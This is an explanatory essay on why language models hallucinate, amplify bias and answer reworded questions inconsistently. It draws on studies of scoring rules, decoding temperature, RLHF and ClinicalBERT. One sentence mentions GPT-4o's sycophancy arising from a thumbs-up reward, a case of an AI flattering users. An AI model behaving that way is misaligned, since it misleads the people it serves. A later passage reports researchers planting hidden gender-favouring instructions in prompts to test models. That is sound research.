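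Some headline rankings now take hallucination into account. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% in the company's main index and the share of non-correct responses that are not hallucinations a weight of 5%. This discourages some guessing, but a model can lose points by learning more, because the hallucination rate is calculated only over questions it didn't answer correctly. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and abstains on 8. Its hallucination rate is 12/20, or 60%, and the two components add 8 + 2 = 10 points to the index. If it then learns the answers to 4 of the 8 questions it had skipped and makes no new mistakes, its rate rises to 12/16, or 75%, and the components add only 8.4 + 1.25 = 9.65 points. By contrast, its net score, right answers minus wrong ones, would rise from 68 to 72.

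HalluHard, the test by Fan and colleagues, measures hallucination in longer answers. It has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and another model asks two follow-up questions in each conversation. Outside programming, the tested models must cite a source for each factual claim, and the hallucination rate is the share of checkable claims whose source does not exist or does not support them. A true statement with the wrong citation therefore counts as a hallucination. In programming, the rate is the share of whole responses that contain at least one invented package, function or similar error.

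| Measure | What counts as an error | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on SimpleQA | Wrong answers | All questions |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | Wrong answers | All responses that are not correct |
| HalluHard, law, research and medicine | Claims with a missing or unsupportive source | Checkable claims |
| HalluHard, programming | Responses with at least one invention | All responses |

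In Fan and colleagues' results from early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, the rates were 53.8% and 38.2%. Newer models have since replaced both. On questions about research papers, web search reduced Claude's share of claims with faulty references from 38.6% to 7.0%, but the cited source still did not support the content of 29.5% of its claims. An automated judge assessed the claims. In a small check of about 120 claims, it agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of content judgments, while the two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%.

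Fan and colleagues also asked models short questions about artworks and papers, some real but little known and others that the researchers had made up. Models abstained more often on the made-up ones. The researchers suggest that models learn nothing about a made-up title in training, but learn just enough about an obscure one to prompt a guess. Joan Tremlett, whose name appears on a few web pages, is like the obscure titles.

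### Is the scoring rule a faulty instruction?

Most tests give zero points for "I don't know". People wrote that rule into the tests' code and can change it, so hallucination might seem to come from a faulty instruction after all.

It does not, by the definition used so far, because correcting the line would not change existing models, and neither would removing the thumbs-up reward behind GPT-4o's sycophancy.

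The objection does correct the simpler view that the training data explain everything. Gaps in the data explain why the model doesn't know the date, but not why an assistant names one anyway, after a stage of training in which its developers could have taught it to abstain. It is mostly this guessing that misleads users, and much of the blame for it lies with the incentives rather than the data. Kalai and colleagues go further and call hallucination an unintended result of training objectives and evaluation incentives "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency".

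Results from GPT-5-mini support this view. A single sentence about scoring moved the model from abstaining on most questions to answering nearly all of them, so the same weights can evidently produce either behaviour. The 4% rates for Gemini 4 show that a leading model can usually abstain when it can't answer correctly.

Other results suggest that incentives are only part of the explanation. The four models in the SimpleQA experiment still answered too often even when a wrong answer lost nine points. Either their estimates of how likely they were to be right were inaccurate, or those estimates had too little effect on whether they answered. Changing the scoring rule for future models would give developers a reason to work on both problems, including through training that rewards calibrated confidence. It would help less with the Einstein and car-wash errors, in which a model can be confident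 for reasons unrelated to grading.

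## How a bias in the data grows in the output

Bias is visible only across many outputs, unlike a wrong birthday, which is an error on its own. A single story about a male engineer is not an error, but bias becomes visible if a model writes a hundred stories about engineers and 80 of the engineers are men. Whether the model has amplified a bias depends on the share of men among the engineers in its training text.

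### Inherited, amplified and introduced biases

A model inherits a bias if its output is as skewed as its training data, and amplifies the bias if its output is more skewed in the same direction. It introduces a bias if the data are balanced or skewed the other way. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, measure amplification as the skew of the output minus the skew of the data:

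A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

G is the percentage of women among the people a model generates for an occupation, and T is the percentage of women in the training examples for that occupation. The result is in percentage points.

| Women in the data | Women in the output | A | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 0 | Inherited |
| 40% | 20% | 20 | Amplified |
| 40% | 45% | −5 | Reduced |
| 50% | 30% | 20 | Introduced |
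| 40% | 60% | 0 | Introduced, in the opposite direction |

The formula needs a separate check on direction, as the last row shows. The majority changes from men in the data to women in the output, but A is zero because both are equally far from an even split. Seshadri and colleagues exclude such occupations from their averages.

Zero on this scale is an even split, which is not necessarily the right answer. Some studies instead compare a model's output with employment statistics, which measures the combined bias of the training data and the model. If the training text already differs greatly from those statistics, the output can too, without the model amplifying anything.

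### Why a good fit does not amplify

Suppose that in the training text "The engineer said that" continues with "he" 60% of the time and with "she" 40%. As with the professors, training pushes the model to match these proportions, so at temperature 1 about 600 of 1,000 continuations will begin with "he".

This result also holds across varied sentences if the model is calibrated. In the places in the text where such a model gives "he" a probability of 0.9, the word comes next 90% of the time, and sampling at temperature 1 would also produce it 90% of the time. The same is true for every other probability, so the total number of times "he" appears matches too.

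If a model's probabilities match the training data within each occupation, and the prompts resemble the training text, amplification must have a further cause, such as the decoding rule or later training. An overall match isn't enough, because a model that gave "he" a probability of 0.6 after every job title could get the overall total right while using "he" for 60% of nurses. The prompts matter because a model may be calibrated on the sentences that people write about engineers but not on a researcher's test questions.

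### Sharpening by the decoding rule

Lowering the temperature to τ raises the odds between two tokens to the power 1/τ. The odds in a 60/40 split are 1.5. At a temperature of 0.5 they become 1.5², or 2.25, a split of about 69/31. Top-p sampling, another common rule, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p and discards the rest.

| Decoding rule | Result from a 60/40 split | Result from a 90/10 split |
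|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 60/40 | 90/10 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 64/36 | 96/4 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 69/31 | 99/1 |
| Top-p with p = 0.9 | 60/40 | 100/0 |
| Greedy | 100/0 | 100/0 |

These figures assume that the prompt leaves the engineer's gender open. After "Maria, an engineer, said that", a good model gives "she" nearly all the probability, so sharpening changes almost nothing. Greedy decoding could therefore produce close to 60% men from a thousand detailed prompts, but 100% men from a thousand copies of one vague prompt.

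Researchers first studied amplification in models that assign labels. Such a model normally outputs its most likely label, which has the same effect as greedy decoding. Zhao and colleagues (2017) found that models predicting several linked labels at once, including gender, exaggerated the biases in their training data. Hall and colleagues (2022) then put artificial biases into classification data to study how the choice of data, model and training method affects amplification. Seshadri and colleagues summarize both studies and take the formula for A from Zhao and colleagues.

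### Rewards that shift the proportions

Preference training can change the proportions in the weights themselves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model learns from people's choices between responses and gives each response a score. Training then raises the language model's average score, with a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before this stage. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, analyse the usual version, which maximizes

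average reward − β × divergence from the earlier model

The divergence is the average, over the new model's responses, of ln(new probability / old probability), and β is the weight of the penalty. The best possible solution multiplies the old probability of each response by exp(reward / β) and rescales. For two responses with rewards r₁ and r₂, this means

new odds = old odds × exp((r₁ − r₂) / β)

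Let the first response be a story about a male engineer and the second a story about a female one, with old odds of 60 to 40:

| Reward gap, r₁ − r₂ | Odds multiplied by | New split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 60/40 |
| β | 2.72 | 80/20 |
| 3β | 20.1 | 97/3 |
| −β | 0.37 | 36/64 |

If stories about men and stories about women get equal rewards, preference training doesn't change the skew. If stories about men get a higher reward and the gap equals the penalty weight, the split becomes 80/20 in their favour. A reward that favours stories about women reduces the skew or reverses it.

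The gap can also come from a reward that has nothing to do with gender. If the stories about men happened to be longer, a reward for length would produce more male engineers. Many reward models favour longer responses. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested one called FsfairX, which picked the better of two responses 95% of the time when it was the longer one but only 78% when it was the shorter. After training on this model's choices, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote responses averaging 2,368 characters, up from 1,968. When the researchers subtracted points for length before choosing, the average was 1,881. They chose from the same pool of candidate responses both times, so the extra length came from the reward.

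### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues show that this method can amplify a preference even if the reward model matches people's preferences perfectly. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the first of two responses. Under the usual assumption about how rewards relate to choices, the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. With β = 1, the trained model matches the raters only if the earlier model was evenly split. If the earlier model also favoured the first response by 60 to 40, the odds multiply, and the trained model favours it by 69 to 31. With β = 0.1, it favours it by 99 to 1.

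Preference collapse is the extreme case, in which the model virtually disregards a minority preference. Without a penalty, the model always gives the majority's answer, even if raters are split 51/49. With a penalty, collapse can come from the earlier model. If that model favours one response by 99 to 1 and 70% of raters prefer the other, training with β = 1 reduces the split only to about 98/2.

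The researchers checked how common such lopsided starting points are by drawing two responses to each prompt from each of two models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The models usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. Length may explain part of this, because longer responses generally have lower probabilities. The test also compares exact texts rather than the opinions they express. A model can give one sentence recommending tea a thousand times the probability of one sentence recommending coffee, and still recommend coffee half the time using different wording.

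Santurkar and colleagues (2023), whom the paper cites, found that language models often gave the dominant opinion in a population a probability of more than 99%.

### Raters' taste for typical text

Raters may also prefer whatever sounds familiar. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that people tend to favour responses that a base model rates as more probable, even among responses matched for correctness. A reward model that learns people's choices perfectly also learns this typicality bias. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore attributes the resulting loss of variety to the preference data as well as the training algorithm. As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose Verbalized Sampling, which means asking a model for several answers together with their probabilities.

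The formula for preference training shows how this taste could amplify a skew. Suppose two responses are equally good, but the reward for each includes a bonus of α × ln(old probability). The new probability is then proportional to the old one raised to the power 1 + α/β. If α equals β, training squares the probabilities and turns 60/40 into 69/31, just as a temperature of 0.5 does. But this sharpening is in the weights, so it remains when the temperature is 1.

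A survey, *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), likewise describes preference training as concentrating probability on a narrow set of favoured responses. Training on sample responses does not always have this effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that a model's output can be less or more varied than the text it should match, depending on the model and the dataset, and that fine-tuning can reduce the mismatch in both cases.

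### Training on model output

A small amplification can grow if each model trains on the previous model's output. Suppose every model fits its training text perfectly and generates all of the next model's training text at a temperature of 0.5. The share of male engineers then rises from 60% to 69%, then 84%, then 96% over three generations. At temperature 1, the expected share stays at 60%, although chance variation in each sample can shift the actual share away from 60% over time.

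These figures hold only if no new human text is added. If people wrote nine-tenths of each new training set, still with 60% men, and the previous model generated the other tenth at a temperature of 0.5, the share of men would settle at about 61%.

People can also pass a model's bias on to later models, according to *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026). The paper cites hiring experiments in which participants copied the racial preferences of a moderately biased model almost exactly and resisted only when the bias was extreme. Such decisions could then affect the text and ratings used to train later models. The experiments are evidence that people adopt a model's bias, but they do not measure whether that bias reaches later models. The paper also points out that many biases have grown in newer models. Those models also differ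 in size, data and training method, so retraining on biased output is only one possible explanation.

### Amplification that comes from the comparison

Marin-Llobet and colleagues reject the idea that models merely mirror their data. Some of their examples are biases that models introduce, such as language models' preference for text written by other language models. In other examples, models show a stronger bias than human participants do. These comparisons do not show that the output is more skewed than the training data, because the participants in an experiment may differ from the people who wrote the training text.

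Even a direct comparison of a model's output with its training data can be misleading. Seshadri and colleagues studied Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text prompts, and the captioned images it learned from. For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 images with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". At first the model seemed to amplify gender bias by an average of 12.57 percentage points.

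However, the prompts never mentioned gender, while nearly 60% of the training captions did, especially when the person's gender was unusual for the occupation. Captions identified the gender of 68% of the female mechanics and 30% of the male ones. For engineers, women made up 25% of all the training images but only 10% of those whose captions left gender out. The model also produced 10% women when the prompt left gender out. Its output matched the training images with similar captions, but comparing it with all the images made it look as if the model had amplified the bias.

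The researchers repeated the calculation with captions more like the prompts, and then used the captions themselves as prompts:

| Comparison | Average amplification, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only the captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
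| Captions used as prompts | 0.68 |
| Captions without gender words used as prompts | 2.05 |

The figure of 0.68 is too low for this purpose, because a caption that mentions a woman prompts the model to draw one. A better estimate is 2.05, about a sixth of the original figure.

This objection weakens any study that finds amplification by asking a model short, artificial questions and comparing the answers with everything in its training data. It does not affect the arithmetic by which temperature and rewards amplify a skew, which holds whatever the prompts are.

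### An open corpus and its model's output

Few developers publish their training text, so few studies can compare a language model's output with it. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison for OLMo 7B, whose developers published its training text, Dolma. For each of 220 occupations, the researchers took a sample of 100,000 documents and counted male and female words in sentences that named the occupation. They also gave 23 prompts per occupation to three versions of OLMo, under four decoding rules, and collected more than 3 million responses. One prompt began "On a typical day, the [occupation] ...".

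| | Average distance from an even split | Women's share compared with Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma sample | 25 points | |
| Base model | 35 points | Lower in nearly all sectors, mostly by 2–16 points |
| After instruction tuning | 21 points | Higher in most occupations |
| After preference training as well | 25 points | Higher in most occupations |

The base model seems to have amplified the skew by 10 points. After preference training, the model's average skew is the same size as the corpus's but mostly favours women, a difference the formula does not capture. The preference data may have contributed, since the accepted answers had a gender imbalance of 12.8%, compared with 20.4% for the rejected ones, and training therefore rewarded the more balanced set.

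The base model's result is puzzling because it appeared even at temperature 1, without preference training. A poor fit could explain it, but so could the difference between prompts and training text that Seshadri and colleagues raised as an objection. The prompts were short and neutral, while Dolma's sentences come from every kind of document. Thaler and colleagues also counted gendered words differently in the corpus and in the model's responses. A sentence such as "The mechanic gave her his card" adds one male and one female word to the corpus count, which moves it towards an even split, but they discarded any response that contained both. A fairer test would give the base model openings from Dolma, let it continue them at temperature 1 and count the results in the same way as the originals.

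The study also found that the decoding rule and the type of prompt together explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share. Temperature could still have an effect, because sharpening lowers women's share in mostly male occupations and raises it in mostly female ones, and these changes partly cancel in this calculation. The differences between occupations are also so large that a shift of a few points would explain little of the total variation.

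### Bias during training

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tracked bias across more than 780 saved versions of models. They used pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence.

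In OLMo 2 1B, most of the bias appeared in the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was also gaining general language ability. Models tended to prefer a stereotype more strongly if its words appeared together more often in the training text. This relationship was absent at the start, emerged within about 2,000 training steps and largely survived post-training. It is good evidence that models inherit biases, but the score cannot measure amplification because it counts a slight preference for the stereotype the same as an overwhelming one.

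The researchers also compared ten models trained on the same data with the same settings but different random starting points. Overall scores on one test differed by only 3.94 percentage points, while scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by 19.44. A single category has fewer sentence pairs than the whole test, so some of that difference may be noise. Still, the data alone do not determine how large each bias will be. Mixing two training collections also did not always produce a score between those of the two collections. On another test, a model trained on three parts of one collection to one part of the other scored 63.5%, while models trained on either collection alone scored 61.0% and 61.9%.

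Post-training can change the overall share of men and women without removing stereotypes about particular jobs. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked four successive versions of OLMo 3 7B for 9,600 stories about workers in 15 occupations, without stating the worker's gender. The odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after instruction tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after training on tasks with checkable answers. If the base model had made half the workers women, the last version would have made 76% of them women. Carpenters and mechanics were still the least likely to be women, and secretaries and nurses the most likely.

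The instruction-tuning data do not explain the increase. Female words were only 7.7% more common in them than male words, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were associated with men. The tuned model's skew towards women was therefore new relative to those data, but it amplified a skew in the base model, which already generated a higher share of women in nearly all the occupations than US employment statistics show. A higher temperature made women less common overall, as expected if higher temperatures weaken the skew.

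The size of the change is uncertain. The base model completed the opening of a first-person description, while the later versions followed an instruction to write a story, so the difference in prompts may explain some of the first increase. The later increases are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. Gadhia and colleagues did not analyse the preference data, which might have rewarded stories about women.

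### An audit of ClinicalBERT

ClinicalBERT fills in missing words in medical text and was trained on notes from a Boston hospital. In *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, Soetan (2026) inserted descriptions of race and gender into 98 sentences from these notes and measured how the probabilities of words such as "refused", "agitated" and "requested" changed, with white men as the reference group. Soetan then compared the direction of each change with how often the word occurred in notes about patients of that race.

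Of the model's 32 statistically significant differences, 21 (65.6%) ran in the opposite direction to those in the notes. For example, "refused" occurred 15.38 times per 10,000 words in notes about Black patients and 7.75 times in those about white patients, but the model gave the word a lower probability when the sentence described a Black woman. Soetan concludes that most of the bias comes from amplification inside the model, not from its training data.

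A model that reverses the direction of a bias has introduced a bias rather than amplified one, and the evidence even for that is weak here. The audit took patients' races from separate hospital records, while the model learned only from the text of the notes. If a note did not mention the patient's race, the model could not have learned to connect its wording with that race. The test sentences state race explicitly, and Soetan acknowledges that such descriptions may be rare in the notes. This is the same problem as with Stable Diffusion's prompts and captions.

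The word counts also seem to be very small. All the published rates for Asian patients are multiples of about 4.76 per 10,000, which is what one occurrence would add in a sample of 2,100 words. By the same reasoning, "agitated" occurred about six times in the notes on Black patients. Its rates were 4.62 for Black patients and 4.38 for white patients, and one fewer occurrence in the notes on Black patients would have reversed their order. The audit still counts these rates as contradicting the model. It also lists only 17 of the 32 significant differences.

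### When a biased prompt agrees with the data

A biased instruction and a biased distribution can also act together. In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to predict whether students would pass a course. The data covered 395 students of mathematics and 649 of Portuguese. In some runs, the prompt contained a hidden instruction to favour women in borderline cases, and in others it contained one to favour men.

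The researchers measured the instruction's effect by adding the drop in the favoured group's predicted failure rate to the rise in the other group's. In mathematics, this total averaged 24.6 percentage points when the instruction favoured women and 9.5 when it favoured men. In Portuguese, the instruction to favour men had the larger effect in all five models. Wu and colleagues explain the reversal by the pass rates, which they say were higher for women in mathematics and for men in Portuguese. If they are right, a biasing prompt has a larger effect when it agrees with the data.

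The simplest model of such an instruction does not predict this. If an instruction doubled the odds of one outcome, it would raise a 60% share to 75% and a 40% share to 57%, so the minority would gain slightly more. The measure could also produce the pattern. Most of the effect came from lower predicted failure rates for the favoured group, and a group with a high predicted failure rate has more room to improve. Two small datasets are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

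The differences between models are clearer. With the instruction to favour women in mathematics, the total change was 8.8 points for GPT-5.4 and 38.7 for Gemini 3. The instruction is faulty by the definition used for Grok's prompts, because deleting it removes the added bias. But the size of that bias depends on the model's weights.

Connecting several copies of a model can increase the effect. In one system, one copy explained patterns in the data, another made predictions, and a third settled disagreements between those predictions and those of a conventional statistical predictor. For Gemini 3, instructing all three copies to favour women changed the predictions by 36.6 points, while the effects of instructing each copy separately added up to 18.8. The combined effect also exceeded the sum for GPT-5.4, but was smaller than the sum for the versions of Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen in the study.

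## Why similar questions get different answers

A model that answers "1 January" to "When was Joan Tremlett born?" may answer "12 March" to "What is Joan Tremlett's birthday?" A user who sees both answers can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the correct date. The model computes a separate set of probabilities for each question, and nothing in ordinary training requires the two sets to match. A program that looks up birthdays in a table would give the same date both times, because it would read the same row for both questions.

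### What the training loss leaves out

The cross-entropy loss is an average over all positions in the training text. Grouping the positions by the text that comes before them gives

L = Σₓ w(x) × ℓ(x)

Here x is a preceding text, w(x) is the share of positions where it occurs, and ℓ(x) is the average loss at those positions. Each ℓ(x) depends only on the probabilities that the model gives after x. To reward agreement, the loss would need another term that compares the probabilities after two texts with the same meaning. The pretraining loss has no such term, although developers can add one in later training.

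Models still answer most reworded questions consistently. If the training text gives the same answer after both wordings of a question, a model that fits the text well in both cases will too. The same weights also process both wordings, so what a model learns from one usually carries over to the other. Neither effect guarantees consistency, especially for facts the model has learned poorly or not at all.

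The loss also barely penalizes small errors in probability. Suppose two dates are equally common in the training text, whatever wording comes before them. The best fit gives each date a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.693, while a model that gives them 0.55 and 0.45 has a loss of 0.698. Making the probabilities equal would reduce the loss by only 0.005, but the difference between them determines which date the model is more likely to produce.

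A model that fits its training text perfectly must sometimes contradict itself, because the wording of a sentence is evidence of who is writing. Suppose self-help books usually write "we only use" before the myth that people use 10% of their brains, while textbooks write "humans use" before the correct figure. A model that matches both kinds of text will repeat the myth after "we only use" and give the correct figure after "humans use".

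### Two answers at 55 and 45 percent

Suppose a model has narrowed Joan Tremlett's birthday down to two dates. After "When was she born?" it gives 1 January a probability of 0.55 and 12 March 0.45. After "What is her birthday?" the probabilities are reversed.

If the model always takes the likeliest answer, it gives 1 January to the first question and 12 March to the second, every time. If it samples at temperature 1, two answers to the same wording agree with probability 0.55² + 0.45², or 0.505. Answers to the two different wordings agree with probability 2 × 0.55 × 0.45, or 0.495. Lower temperatures widen the difference:

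| Temperature | Two answers to the same wording agree | Answers to the two wordings agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 48% |
| 0.1 | 79% | 21% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

At temperature 0, this model therefore looks reliable to someone who repeats a question, because it gives the same answer each time, but its answers to the two wordings always contradict each other. At temperature 1, the change of wording hardly matters, and nearly all the disagreement comes from random sampling.

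The contradiction at temperature 0 depends on the two dates having almost the same probability. If the model gave 1 January a probability of 0.95 after one wording and 0.90 after the other, greedy decoding would produce 1 January both times, and sampled answers to the two wordings would agree 86% of the time. With the probabilities in the original table for Joan Tremlett, two sampled answers to the same question match only about once in 350 attempts, if the dates that the table groups together are about equally likely.

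### Variation from server load

At temperature 0, the same question should always get the same answer. On most commercial services it doesn't, and the reason is the arithmetic.

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary on OpenAI's user forum of an article by Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

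In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab showed that this variation comes mainly from changes in how many requests a server processes together. Many engineers had blamed the chips, which perform thousands of operations in parallel and may finish them in an unpredictable order. Servers group requests from several users into a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the batch size affects how the software splits long sums into blocks, and therefore how it rounds them. As a result, one user's answer can change because other people sent requests at the same moment.

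The differences are tiny, so they matter only when two tokens are almost equally likely. But once a different token appears, everything after it can change. In the lab's test, a large Qwen model wrote about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City", both of which are correct.

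The lab fixed the problem by rewriting three kinds of operation so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Willison (2025) reports that the lab published the code and a demonstration of the model Qwen3-8B running deterministically. LMSYS then built the same approach into SGLang, its software for running models.

Variation from server load is therefore an engineering fault that a code change alone removes. This fix makes answers repeatable but not more accurate. A model with the 55/45 split would still answer 1 January to one question and 12 March to the other, because that difference is in the weights.

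| Source of variation | How to isolate it | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Repeat the same wording at an ordinary temperature | A temperature of 0 |
| Server load | Repeat the same wording at a temperature of 0 | Code whose results do not depend on batch size |
| Wording | Change the wording, with the other two removed | Different weights |

### Ambiguity and self-consistency

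Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, use two measures of how much a model's answers depend on the prompt. Both require several versions of a prompt that ask the same thing:

- Ambiguity is the share of questions in a test for which at least two versions get different answers.
- Self-consistency is the probability that two randomly chosen versions of one question get the same answer.

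If fₐ is the share of versions that get answer a, the self-consistency of a question is

SC = Σₐ fₐ²

Suppose a question has ten versions. If nine get the answer 1 January and one gets 12 March, the self-consistency is 0.81 + 0.01, or 0.82. If the versions split evenly between the two dates, it is 0.50. Both questions count fully towards ambiguity, so it doesn't distinguish one odd answer from an even split. Ambiguity also can't fall when researchers add versions, so a study with twenty versions tends to report a higher figure than one with five.

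Ganesh and colleagues use the term "prompt multiplicity" for cases where different versions of a prompt lead to similar overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions. They tested 16 openly available models on eight sets of questions. The table shows results, in percentages, for the largest model from each family on two of these sets, TruthfulQA and the medical test Med-HALT.

| Model | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ambiguity | Med-HALT accuracy | Med-HALT ambiguity |
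|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20.1 | 22.9 | 29.0 | 52.3 |
| Pythia-12B | 20.3 | 19.6 | 28.2 | 50.1 |
| Bloom-7.1B | 23.2 | 18.4 | 28.5 | 56.4 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33.0 | 21.8 | 34.8 | 60.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 39.3 | 17.1 | 34.6 | 31.0 |
| OPT-30B | 22.6 | 23.4 | 28.3 | 50.0 |

Accuracy on Med-HALT barely changed between versions of the prompts, with a standard deviation below 0.5 percentage points for five of the six models and 0.62 for Bloom. Yet every model except Llama 3 gave more than one answer to at least half of the questions.

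Accuracy can stay the same even when many answers change, because newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones. A model that chose at random among four options would score about 25% on every version of a long test, but about three-quarters of its answers would change from one version to the next. Earlier researchers reworded the prompts of hallucination tests and found that accuracy was stable, but did not check whether individual answers had changed.

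These figures are weaker evidence about ordinary rewording than they seem. For Med-HALT, Ganesh and colleagues shuffled the order of the answer options instead of rewording the questions. They also took as each model's answer the option whose text had the highest probability per token, which may not match the answer the model would write in conversation. And the models are old and small by current standards.

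### Persistent and random errors

Wrong answers that look the same in a test can have different causes. One Med-HALT question describes a woman who is 28 weeks pregnant and has fever and joint pain. Her doctors are testing her for Lyme disease. Llama 3 8B and its instruction-tuned version both got the treatment wrong on the original prompt. When Ganesh and colleagues shuffled the options, the untuned model changed its answer with their order. The tuned model chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy, every time.

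Ganesh and colleagues call a question prompt-agnostic if its self-consistency is at least 0.8 and prompt-sensitive if it is lower. They count errors on prompt-agnostic questions as persistent. They count all answers to prompt-sensitive questions as random, even the correct ones, because another version of the prompt might have produced a false one. By this standard, accuracy scores overstated the models' knowledge. Accuracy on TruthfulQA and Med-HALT was typically 25–30%, but the models gave consistently correct answers to only 15–20% of the questions.

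Most errors on TruthfulQA were persistent, while a much larger share of those on Med-HALT were random. Ganesh and colleagues suggest that persistent errors come from myths, outdated statements or partial information in the training text, and random ones from guessing. This fits the design of TruthfulQA, which deliberately collects falsehoods that people often repeat. But the researchers shuffled the worked examples before each question in TruthfulQA, and the answer options in Med-HALT. If models are more sensitive to the order of options than to the order of examples, this could explain part of the difference between the tests.

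An error's persistence across wordings is also only a clue to its cause. A model may answer "Einstein" instead of "Fermi" under every wording because a strong association outweighs a fact it has stored, rather than because it learned a falsehood. A guess can also persist. If 1 January were slightly more probable than every other date under every wording, a model at temperature 0 would give it each time, and its self-consistency would be a perfect 1.

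Someone who gets two different birthdays for the same person knows that something is wrong. With a persistent error, asking again doesn't reveal the mistake, and everyone who asks gets the same falsehood.

### What uncertainty detectors detect

Many methods for detecting hallucinations measure how uncertain a model is. One of the best known is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024. It works in three steps:

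1. The model answers the same question several times, with random sampling.
2. Another model groups the answers by meaning, so that "30 November" and "She was born on November 30th" count as one.
3. A formula measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups: SE = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c), where p(c) is the share of answers in group c.

Grouping by meaning matters because a model can state a single fact in many ways. Entropy over the exact words would make such a model look uncertain. With ten answers to each question, the results might look like this:

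| Answers | Groups | Semantic entropy | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten different birthdays for Joan Tremlett | 10 | 2.30 | At most one |
| Einstein's birthday, in varying words | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| "People use 10% of their brains", in varying words | 1 | 0 | No |

The method flags the invented birthdays but gives the myth the same score as Einstein's birthday. Farquhar and colleagues intended it to detect arbitrary errors and did not claim that it catches falsehoods a model repeats.

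If a model gives different answers to two wordings of a question, at most one of them is correct. So if the answers match with probability s, the model's average accuracy over the two wordings is at most (1 + s)/2. For example, a model whose answers match half the time can be at most 75% accurate. Even answers that always match don't guarantee any minimum accuracy, because they may always be wrong.

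Ganesh and colleagues tested four related detectors, though not semantic entropy itself, on three question sets. For each of their 16 models, they compared the average scores of correct and incorrect answers, and then of prompt-agnostic and prompt-sensitive ones. The scores differed significantly by prompt sensitivity in 11 of the 12 combinations of detector and question set, and by correctness in 6. On TruthfulQA, where most errors are persistent, no detector separated correct answers from incorrect ones.

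Ganesh and colleagues conclude that the detectors detect consistency rather than correctness. That is right for TruthfulQA but too strong in general, since three of the four detectors distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones on each of the other two tests. When most errors are random, a detector of inconsistency will catch many of them. The comparison also used only averages, so it does not show how well a detector works on individual answers.

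An experiment with scientific sentences shows confident error more clearly. Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025), in *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, asked seven older models whether sentences from medical abstracts described a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship. Random guessing would get 25% right. The most accurate model, from the Qwen family, got only 32.8% right but usually gave its answer a probability above 95%. An entropy-based detector would have rated its answers as more reliable than those of any other model tested.

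The same experiment shows that rewording a sentence can change a model's probabilities with almost no change in its accuracy. Accuracy was almost identical on the original and reworded sentences, but for the Pythia models, entropy was significantly higher on the reworded ones, meaning the probabilities were more evenly spread. This barely affected their accuracy because these models were close to guessing on both sets of sentences.

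### Experiments with reworded questions

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested how rewording questions affects models' answers. They took almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six standard tests and used GPT-4o mini to reword each one five times, keeping the answer options in the same order. They then gave the original and reworded questions to 34 models and counted the most probable option as the model's answer.

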